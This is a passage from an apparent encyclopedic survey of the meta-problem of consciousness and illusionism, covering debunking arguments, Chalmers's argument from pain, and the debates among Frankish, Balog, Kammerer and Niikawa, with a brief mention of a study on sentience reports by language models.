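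The proposal also isn't topic-neutral. Fernando and colleagues reject Dennett's view that there is nothing more to seeing pink than judging that one does, and they say that words leave out the richness of lived experience. An illusionist could restate the idea in terms of signals in the optic nerve, and the argument about lost information would still work. Fernando and colleagues say that their account neither proves nor disproves that there is an explanatory gap. It is meant to explain only why people keep asking about one.

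Chalmers would also like researchers to test such proposals by building artificial systems with the suggested mechanism and seeing whether they produce reports like ours. Luke Muehlhauser and Buck Shlegeris wrote a simple program of this kind, which produced a few statements similar in structure to human ones. Large language models are a poor substitute for such programs. Kaiser and Enderby (2026), in *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models*, questioned models with 0.6 billion to 120 billion parameters. On general questions about sentience, one model gave "yes" an average probability of 0.97 for human beings and 0.12 for itself. Classifiers trained on the models' internal activity gave no clear evidence that their denials of sentience were untruthful. This suggests that a system can describe people as conscious without describing itself that way. It is weak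 evidence about why people find consciousness puzzling, because the models learned to talk about consciousness from human writing, and Kaiser and Enderby asked the models whether they were sentient, not whether sentience seemed hard to explain.

### Balog's objection

Chalmers needed the sense of acquaintance to distinguish pains from beliefs. Balog argues in *Disillusioned* that he can't describe this sense without appealing to consciousness, and that the meta-problem is therefore not an easy problem after all.

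Her first example is a person who likes all carnations except bright red ones. When offered a red carnation, this person thinks "I don't want this carnation in my house." The thought does not mention colour, but an explanation that left colour out would wrongly predict the same thought about a pink carnation. Similarly, Chalmers can remove the word "consciousness" from a problem intuition, but an explanation that leaves consciousness out may predict the intuition where people don't have it.

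To show that this could happen, Balog imagines yogis who can pick out some of their brain states directly, just by being in them. The states do not feel like anything, and the yogis admit they don't know what these states are. Apart from the missing feeling, their concepts work almost exactly like ordinary concepts of experience. Balog thinks the yogis would not find these states mysterious in the way people find pain mysterious, and that only consciousness, or acquaintance with it, explains the difference.

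The example works only if the yogis and ordinary people do not differ in any other relevant way. Balog has matched the features that Chalmers lists, but his list is admittedly incomplete. A state that fits into a detailed scale of similarities, as colour experiences do, or that is hard to ignore, as pain is, might puzzle the person who has it for reasons we could state in topic-neutral terms. Balog shows that nobody has yet given a sufficient list of such features, but it is less clear that such a list is impossible.

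Balog is a physicalist, so she accepts that a complete neuroscience could in principle explain every brain process involved in a problem intuition. But she says this would be a different project from Chalmers's, because it would explain patterns of neural activity, whereas he wanted to explain judgements described in everyday language. She adds that an illusionist could not use the neural explanation to show that consciousness plays no part, because consciousness might be one of the things the neuroscientist was describing under another name.

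### The debunking argument

The illusionist needs to get from "we can explain these beliefs without mentioning consciousness" to "we should not trust them". Chalmers, who is not an illusionist, sets out the argument on the illusionists' behalf:

1. There is a correct explanation of people's beliefs about consciousness that is independent of consciousness.
2. If there is such an explanation, those beliefs are not justified.
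3. So people's beliefs about consciousness are not justified.

Some atheists argue similarly that belief in gods is unjustified because psychologists can explain it without supposing that any gods exist. Someone who accepted the same conclusion about belief in consciousness would have little reason left to think that consciousness exists, although it still could.

The first of Chalmers's three replies is that a pain can be part of the belief about it, much as Gertler holds, so a zombie twin could not have the same belief. A topic-neutral explanation would then cover only the inclination, which the twin shares, to make certain judgements and reports.

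He also denies that a belief about consciousness gets its justification from its causes. If acquaintance with a pain justifies the belief in it, explaining what caused the belief without mentioning the pain does not weaken that justification. But Closer to Truth quotes Joseph Levine's remark that it is unclear how acquaintance with the contents of experience can serve as data for a theory.

In the third reply, which does not rely on a special theory of belief or justification, Chalmers points out that "independent" can mean several things. A neuroscientist could explain why Anna believes there is a table in front of her by describing only her brain. The same brain activity could occur if she were hallucinating, but in the ordinary case her belief is justified because a table caused the activity. A physicist could explain her belief by describing particles without using the word "table", but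 some of those particles would make up the table.

A solution to the meta-problem would show only that one can explain the beliefs without *mentioning* consciousness. If zombies are possible, the same processes could also have occurred without consciousness. Both points hold for Anna's belief about the table too. To make the second premise plausible, the illusionist has to show that consciousness doesn't cause the processes behind the beliefs, doesn't constitute them and isn't constituted by them. A topic-neutral explanation shows none of this.

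The reply blocks the argument as stated, but the realist still has to explain how a felt pain leads someone to say that pain could not be physical. Nobody has yet traced that process, whereas we can explain the table's role by tracing the light from it to Anna's eyes.

### Right by coincidence

Chalmers thinks that his replies succeed, but he still feels some discomfort, which he turns into a second argument:

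1. There is an explanation of people's intuitions about consciousness that is independent of consciousness.
2. If there is such an explanation, and the intuitions are correct, their correctness is a coincidence.
3. The correctness of the intuitions is not a coincidence.
4. So the intuitions are not correct.

This argument concerns the inclinations that people share with their zombie twins and doesn't mention justification, so the first two replies no longer help. The comparison with tables still helps, because the table causes Anna's belief in it, so it is no coincidence that she has that belief.

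The comparison fails for a dualist who thinks that consciousness has no effects. Such a dualist can say that laws of nature connect certain brain processes with certain experiences, so that people who say they are in pain generally are. But then it seems lucky that the laws are as they are. Under different laws, the processes that make people groan and complain of pain might have come with pleasure, and people would still have groaned and complained.

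Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence and rationality, makes this point against Chalmers in *Zombies! Zombies?* (2008). He thinks zombies appeal to people who picture consciousness as a listener that hears the mind's inner speech but does nothing. People can easily imagine removing such a listener. But a person can shut their eyes, notice that they are aware, and say aloud "I am aware that I am aware." The listener then seems to have affected what the person said.

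Yudkowsky also draws on the familiar point that a philosopher's zombie twin would write the same papers because of the same physical causes. Someone who says that consciousness has no effects therefore has to believe both in the mysterious redness of red and in a separate reason why people talk about it. Chalmers recognised this consequence in 1996 and called it "at once delightful and disturbing". Yudkowsky called Chalmers's acceptance of it "the largest bullet ever bitten in the history of time". He thought Descartes's theory, in which the immaterial mind moves the body, was simpler, though he didn't endorse it.

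This is a powerful objection to the view that consciousness has no effects. But Yudkowsky treats that view as part of believing that zombies are possible, and a person can believe they are possible without holding it. Consciousness might cause physical effects in this world while something else causes exactly the same effects in the zombie world, so that the atoms would move identically in both.

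### Consciousness at work in the brain

By 2018 Chalmers thought that realists should accept something like realizationism, the view he favours. On this view, consciousness realizes, or carries out, the processes that produce the intuitions, much as neurons carry out the steps of a sum. A topic-neutral explanation would list the steps correctly, and consciousness would carry them out.

Chalmers mentions two ways this might happen. A non-physical consciousness might act on the brain, as Descartes believed. Or consciousness, perhaps in some very simple form, might underlie all matter. Physics describes the structure of what particles do, and on this view consciousness is what has that structure. He concedes that it is far from obvious how consciousness could play the required part in either case.

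Even if consciousness helps produce people's intuitions about it, those intuitions might be right partly by luck. If something other than consciousness could have carried out the same steps, people would have had the same intuitions and been wrong. Hedda Hassel Mørch's work suggests a way to remove this luck. She argues that experiences have causal powers by their nature, so that pain, for example, makes creatures avoid things because of what it is. A strong version would be that nothing except consciousness could play its part in producing the intuitions, in which case they would not be right by luck. But a physical duplicate of a person would then also have to be conscious, so a dualist who accepted the strong version could no longer argue from zombies. Chalmers hopes for an explanation that ties the processes to consciousness by their nature and still leaves zombies possible, but he says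 nobody has one yet.

Chalmers applies the same requirement to scientific theories of consciousness. If a mechanism is the basis of consciousness, it ought to help explain why people say they are conscious. According to integrated information theory, consciousness depends on how much a system integrates information. But the theory also implies that a simulation of a person could make all the same reports without integrating any information. Integration therefore does not seem essential to explaining the reports. Chalmers presents this as a challenge to the theory rather than a refutation.

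### Does a solution favour either side?

Chalmers hopes that solving the meta-problem will shed light on the hard problem. White (2021), in *The Hard Problem Isn't Getting Any Easier*, doubts it, because each of the main positions on the hard problem has its own solution to the meta-problem. Dualists can say that non-physical experiences help produce the intuitions. Physicalists who believe in experience can say that experiences are among the physical states involved, and that people misjudge their nature. Strong illusionists can say that the same brain processes occur but involve no experiences. All three could agree with a neuroscientist about every step, so White thinks nobody can choose among their explanations without having already taken a side.

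Chalmers tried to rule out the middle position by arguing that it does nothing to dissolve the hard problem. Even if experience only seems to be non-physical, one can still ask why there is something it is like to be a person. White answers that a theory might be right about where the intuitions come from without answering that question. Rejecting the theory for this reason assumes that a solution to one problem must help with the other.

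White is also less worried than Chalmers about debunking. He says that if a rival theory can explain the same evidence, the evidence does not decide between the theories, but neither has been shown to be false. He adds that realists have other evidence, including what they find when they reflect on their experience. The first point is correct, though it gives realists no positive support. The second will not persuade an illusionist, who aims to explain away those reflections.

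White counts a solution as shedding significant light only if it rules out one of the three positions, but a solution could matter without doing that. People's inclination to judge that they have experiences is strong evidence for realism over illusionism only while illusionists cannot explain it. If Shabasson or someone else explained it well, realism would lose nearly all the support that the inclination had given it, though it would not be refuted. Realists who take their evidence to be the pain itself, and not their inclination to report it, would have no reason to change their minds.

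## Is it beyond doubt that anyone feels pain?

A realist who offers a pain as evidence assumes that the pain exists. Strong illusionists deny that it does, if "pain" means something felt. *Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness* (Frankish 2016) introduces the view by comparing consciousness with psychokinesis, the supposed power to move things by thought alone. A scientist who sees an apparent case of psychokinesis can revise physics to make room for it, try to explain it by a known force, or look for a trick. Similarly, dualists want to revise the scientific picture to make room for experience, and most physicalists hope to explain experience with existing science. Frankish takes the third approach and treats felt experience as an illusion to be explained.

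### What strong illusionists deny

Frankish agrees that when someone stubs a toe, their brain represents damage of a certain intensity at a certain place. He also agrees that the person is distressed, pulls the foot away, remembers the event and can report it, and that introspection detects a real physical property of the brain state, which he calls quasi-phenomenal. He denies only that the state has a phenomenal property, a felt quality that makes it like something to be in that state. He says introspection misrepresents this complicated physical property as a simple felt one.

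Weak illusionists say that felt qualities exist but lack some features they seem to have, such as being private or impossible to describe. Many physicalists hold this view. Frankish thinks it is unstable, because its defenders have to explain what is left of felt qualities without those features, and why it is anything more than a quasi-phenomenal property.

He borrows an example from the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey. Richard Gregory built an ungainly solid object that looks, from exactly the right angle, like a Penrose triangle, a figure that cannot exist in three dimensions. People's eyes respond reliably to this real object, although there is no such triangle. Dennett drew a comparison with the icons on a computer screen, which let people control the machine although they correspond only loosely to anything inside it.

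Frankish doesn't want people to stop talking about how pain feels. He thinks everyday talk about the quality of experience works like talk about a play. Someone who has just watched *King Lear* may say that Lear's anguish was heart-breaking, and the remark makes sense even though nobody on stage was in anguish and it isn't about the actor's gestures. But the comparison doesn't account for the theatregoer, who is really moved. Frankish has to say that nobody inside the head is watching the show, and that being fooled by it consists of many reactions spread across brain systems that are not themselves conscious.

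He therefore accepts that people are zombies in the technical sense, but rejects Chalmers's description of a zombie as dark inside. In his view, an inner life just is the kind of introspection that creates this illusion, and a physical duplicate would have that introspection too.

### An illusion that nobody feels

An illusion of pain that itself hurt would not support Frankish's view, so he treats the illusion as a representation, or a disposition to judge, whose content depends on its causes and effects. Chalmers, who rejects the view, gives the clearest model for it. People judge that they see fine detail across the whole visual field, and they can be wrong about this without having a second, detailed experience of the illusion. A strong illusionist says the same about every experience. This goes much further, because in the visual case there is still an experience for the judgement to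 be wrong about, but it is not contradictory.

Derk Pereboom suggested a different answer, which Frankish (2016) calls coherent in *Not Disillusioned*. An illusionist could admit that the illusion itself seems to have a feel, and say that this is a further illusion. The series of illusions need not go on forever, because people do not endlessly introspect on their own introspection.

Searle thought any such account was bound to fail. In a 1997 passage that Frankish quotes, he wrote that for consciousness "the existence of the appearance is the reality". He meant that if it seems to someone exactly as if they are having conscious experiences, then they are having them. In a 2017 lecture quoted by Chalmers, Galen Strawson called the denial of consciousness "the most remarkable episode in the whole history of ideas" and dated it to the twentieth century. That date is doubtful, because Jay Garfield's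 work, which Frankish cites, suggests that the Buddhist philosopher Vasubandhu reached a similar view long before modern science.

Frankish grants Searle's point if "seems" describes a felt appearance. But illusionists use the word to mean that the person represents themselves as being in pain, and a representation can be false. Searle's principle shows that illusionists must not use "seems" in the felt sense, but not that anything seems to anyone in that sense.

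In another version of the objection, someone who doubts that there is a green patch in front of them can retreat to saying that there seems to be one, but cannot retreat further and say that there only seems to seem to be one. Frankish agrees that nobody has an everyday procedure for correcting a sincere, attentive report of experience. But he suggests, following Dennett, that the person's authority may be like a novelist's authority over a story, which does not come from observing the characters accurately.

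Dennett also argued that realists cannot explain this authority. Suppose a realist looks at a picture that repeatedly changes colour, and at first fails to notice. If the felt colours changed each time the picture did, people can miss changes in their own experience. If they changed only once the realist noticed, they seem to be products of judgement. And if the realist doesn't know which happened, it is hard to see what could settle the question. A realist can accept the first option with little damage to realism, because failing to notice a change in an experience is very different from having no experience.

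Some realists try to rule out error by appealing to acquaintance, a direct awareness that is supposed to guarantee that its object exists. Frankish objects that this guarantee would be useless to the person who had it. To think or talk about a pain, a brain has to represent it, and representations can be wrong, so the person's thoughts about the pain would still not be certain. Even if the pain is literally part of the thought, as Gertler and others say, that would not make the thought *about* the pain, just as putting iron filings into a symbol would not make it a symbol for iron.

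Anna Giustina has recently argued that a basic kind of introspection gives people infallible knowledge of how their experience appears. In *The Realist Dilemma*, Beghetto (2023) argues that Giustina has to choose between a notion of infallibility that leaves it possible that illusionism is true and people are merely under the illusion of being infallible, and one that makes it doubtful that this kind of introspection gives people infallible knowledge. If Beghetto is right, realists have not shown that illusionism is impossible, though it may still be false.

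### Chalmers's argument from pain

Chalmers thinks illusionism is coherent and false, and that a very short argument shows it:

1. There are times when people feel pain.
2. Strong illusionism implies that nobody ever does.
3. Strong illusionism is therefore false.

He models it on G. E. Moore, who held up his hands to prove that there is an external world. Moore thought that "here is a hand" is more certain than any premise a sceptic could use against it.

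An illusionist might object that people do feel pain, in the sense that they register damage and mind it. Chalmers replies that this is not the sense in which people obviously feel pain. He would rather illusionists denied the first premise outright, as he says Dennett did in a 1978 paper on why nobody can make a computer that feels pain.

Chalmers then imagines how the argument would continue. The illusionist complains that the first premise begs the question. The realist answers that people found it obvious before they had any philosophical theory, and that it is more obvious than any theory that leads people to illusionism. The illusionist agrees that it is obvious, but says that obvious claims can be false and that illusionism predicts people will find this one obvious. The realist accepts the prediction.

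Up to this point, the realist and the illusionist have each given reasons that the other can recognise. Then the realist says that the evidence was always that people feel pain, not that they find this obvious. The illusionist does not accept this as genuine evidence. From here on, each can only repeat their position.

The illusionist also argues that the realist's disbelief confirms illusionism, because illusionism predicts it. This claims too much, since realism predicts the disbelief too. When the realist objects that being a person would be nothing like *this* if illusionism were true, the illusionist replies that "this" could mean how being a person seems or how it really is, and that the two differ. That reply works only if the seeming is unfelt, which the realist has denied from the start. Chalmers finds the illusionist's side of the exchange more interesting and compares the realist's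 to stamping a foot, but he still thinks the realist is right.

### Who begs the question?

An argument doesn't beg the question merely because an opponent rejects a premise, or anyone could defeat any argument by rejecting one. But the premise needs some support besides the conclusion, and the realist says that the pain itself supplies it. If there are felt pains, a person with toothache may well have excellent grounds for the first premise, whatever an illusionist says; otherwise the person has only a strong conviction. So whether the realist has independent support depends on whether realism is true, and the argument cannot persuade anyone who doubts realism.

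Illusionists have the same difficulty. Frankish says that introspective reports are data for scientists to interpret, and that theory can lead us to revise any observation, including one about our own minds. This assumes that the evidence is the report rather than the pain, which anyone who believes in acquaintance rejects. Dennett urged researchers to investigate the mundane possibility of an illusion before turning to exotic theories. Frankish notes the objection that this policy doesn't apply if illusionists have denied the very thing to be explained, and he replies that the objection begs the question. It does, but the policy is neutral only if there might be nothing more to explain than the illusion.

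Philip Goff pointed out that evidence need not be certain. Frankish replied that if realists admit their evidence is open to doubt, illusionists will be happy to argue on those terms. The two sides can then compare how plausible their premises are, which is what Moore recommended.

On those terms illusionists have a harder time than Frankish suggests. They can turn Chalmers's zombie argument around by accepting that zombies are possible, insisting that physicalism is true, and concluding that people have no experiences for a zombie to lack. But Balog (2023) observes in *The Abolition of Phenomena* that illusionists are ready to give up experience but not the principle that links conceivability with possibility, even though the principle is far easier to doubt. Many physicalists already reject it.

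Frankish also argues, without relying on the principle, that when something resists physical explanation, or people can detect it from only one point of view, the simplest explanation is that it is an illusion. He says that even a remote possibility that people are wrong about phenomenal consciousness makes a strong case that they are. But a remote possibility needs a great deal of support before it becomes the best explanation. The illusion explanation of psychokinesis has that support, because conjurors have repeatedly shown how to fake it, whereas there is no agreed case of a person who seemed to feel something and felt nothing.

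### Why illusionism is so hard to believe

In *Can you believe it?*, Kammerer argues that illusionists have neglected the fact that most people find their theory close to absurd. He calls the problem of explaining this the illusion meta-problem. People don't show such resistance to ordinary illusions. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal, but people who measure them accept that they are equal, even though the lines still look unequal.

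People find the claim that experience is an illusion hard to imagine as well as hard to believe. Kammerer (2019), in *The illusion of conscious experience*, points out that he is quite sure he has two hands but can easily imagine hallucinating them. He cannot clearly imagine seeming, in introspection, to experience red when he does not. Simple mistakes about experience are easier to imagine. In one well-known example, a blindfolded student at a fraternity initiation expects a razor at his throat, feels an icicle and judges for a moment that he is in pain. People can understand that he mistook a sensation of cold for pain. They find it much harder to imagine that he had no pain even though everything appeared to him just as it does in pain.

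Kammerer proposes that people think about experience using an inborn theory of mind, which works automatically and which they cannot inspect. According to this inborn theory, a thing appears to someone when they are in an inner state that resembles the thing more closely than any other state they could be in. If a red rose appears to Julie, the theory implies that she is in the state that most resembles the presence of a red rose. People call that state an experience of a red rose. She could be in it when no rose is there, so people easily understand hallucinations.

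Now suppose that an *experience* of a red rose appears to Julie. By the standards of the inborn theory, she must be in the state that most resembles an experience of a red rose. Nothing resembles that experience more closely than the experience itself, so she must have one. On this theory, an experience can never appear to someone who doesn't have it, so "experience is an illusion" sounds like a contradiction.

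Kammerer thinks that the inborn theory is false and that nothing in the mind works as it describes. People can avoid the contradiction by using a technical notion of appearance, such as a brief disposition to believe something, one that knowledge does not remove. Illusionism is then consistent but still not intuitive.

If this is right, people would find it obvious that they feel pain, and absurd to deny it, whether or not anyone ever felt any. These reactions therefore cannot settle whether anyone does. Kammerer concludes only that the implausibility of illusionism should not count against it if there are good independent reasons to accept it. His theory of how people think about experience does not supply those reasons. He says it is compatible with realism too, and he offers it only as a possible explanation, without experimental evidence. It also does not answer a realist whose evidence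 is the pain itself, since that realist is not arguing from obviousness.

### Can one know without evidence that illusionism is false?

Balog thinks illusionism is false a priori, in the loose sense that a person needs no evidence beyond having an experience to see that it is false. She starts from the concepts people use when they attend to their own experience. When someone attends to their anger and thinks "I feel like this", the anger is part of the thought, so the thought could not occur without it. An illusionist has to say something like "I am aware of what appears to be anger, but there is no anger". Balog argues that anyone who says this sincerely has used the anger to form the thought.

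She compares this with Descartes, who could not doubt that he was thinking. His argument fits thought better than pain. Doubting that one is thinking is itself thinking, so the doubt refutes itself, but doubting that one is in pain is not itself painful. That doubt would refute itself only if the pain were part of it, and illusionists deny that there are any felt pains. As Balog says, they still need to explain why the pain seems to be part of the thought, but they can lack that explanation without contradicting themselves.

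Her other argument is harder to answer. She asks how people acquired such a rich stock of concepts for feelings if nobody has ever felt anything. People have a concept of ghosts because certain sights and sounds misled them, but that explanation relies on appearances, so it doesn't carry over to concepts of appearances themselves. If the concepts for feelings refer to properties that nothing has, Balog asks what miracle could connect people to so many of those properties. If they don't refer at all, they should be meaningless "mental junk", and they do not seem to be.

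Frankish suggests that such a concept may have two parts, a general idea of a simple inner quality and an ability to recognise a particular brain state. Similarly, someone at a séance can talk about "that kind of ectoplasm" and pick out the same piece of cheesecloth every time, although there is no ectoplasm. Frankish's proposal explains how people could consistently apply a concept to their states even if it fits none of them, but not where the general idea of a felt quality came from. He mentions that it might be inborn, learned from other people or worked out by each person, and admits that he has only a sketch. Illusionism's lack of a full answer to Balog's question is a serious gap, but it is not the a priori refutation she was looking for.

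### Are they talking about the same thing?

Niikawa (2021), in *Illusionism and Definitions of Phenomenal Consciousness*, finds it odd that competent philosophers disagree about whether a claim is even open to doubt, and suspects that they mean different things by it. Niikawa starts with a standard definition, on which a state is phenomenally conscious if the person feels some way in virtue of being in it. Philosophers have added various conditions to this definition, and for each version Niikawa asks whether anyone could reasonably doubt that some state fits it.

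| What the definition adds | Open to reasonable doubt? |
|---|---|
| Nothing | No |
| The person can pick out the feeling by attending to it | No |
| The feeling includes colours, tastes and smells as people experience them | No |
| The feeling *seems* different from anything physical or functional | No |
| The feeling *is* different from anything physical or functional | Yes |
| The feeling is ineffable, intrinsic or private | Yes |
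| If it appears to someone that they feel something, they do | Depends on whether the definition also makes the feeling non-physical |

Niikawa concludes that the dispute is about terminology. Realists use a definition that everyone can accept, and illusionists use one that makes experience non-physical from the start. Niikawa adds that such a dispute may still be important and difficult, because people have good reasons to prefer one meaning of the term over another.

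Some of what Frankish says supports Niikawa's diagnosis. He accepts that people are in pain, feel sad and see blue, in the ordinary sense of those words. But he also denies that experiences have what-it's-like properties "whether physical or non-physical", so he isn't objecting only to non-physical feelings. The diagnosis fits some exchanges between the two sides, but it understates what Frankish denies.

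Schwitzgebel tried to give both sides a definition they could share. He listed clear examples of conscious and nonconscious states, and defined phenomenal consciousness as the most obvious feature that the conscious ones have and the others lack. The definition leaves open whether that feature is private, ineffable or physical. Frankish welcomed it and said illusionists could accept it too. The shared feature might be that all the conscious states dispose people to judge, wrongly, that those states have felt qualities.

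If "feel pain" has only Schwitzgebel's thin meaning, the first premise of Chalmers's argument is safe, but the second is false, because strong illusionists do not deny that people feel pain in that sense. If the phrase means that the pain really hurts and does not merely dispose people to judge that it hurts, the second premise is true and the illusionist rejects the first. Chalmers intends the richer meaning. He does not need to include privacy or ineffability in it, and most realists do not want to. A thinner definition therefore removes some false disagreements, but realists and illusionists still disagree about what the shared feature is.

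Martine Nida-Rümelin also picks out experience by examples. She adds that having a feeling and being aware of it are the same thing, so the feeling cannot be an illusion. Frankish answers that he cannot see how a physical state could reveal itself to a physical system in this way. As a physicalist, he therefore takes the sense of direct awareness to be part of the illusion. Nida-Rümelin doesn't think consciousness fits the standard scientific picture, so she has no reason to accept his physicalism. Frankish says that they are "close to bedrock here" and takes the argument no further.
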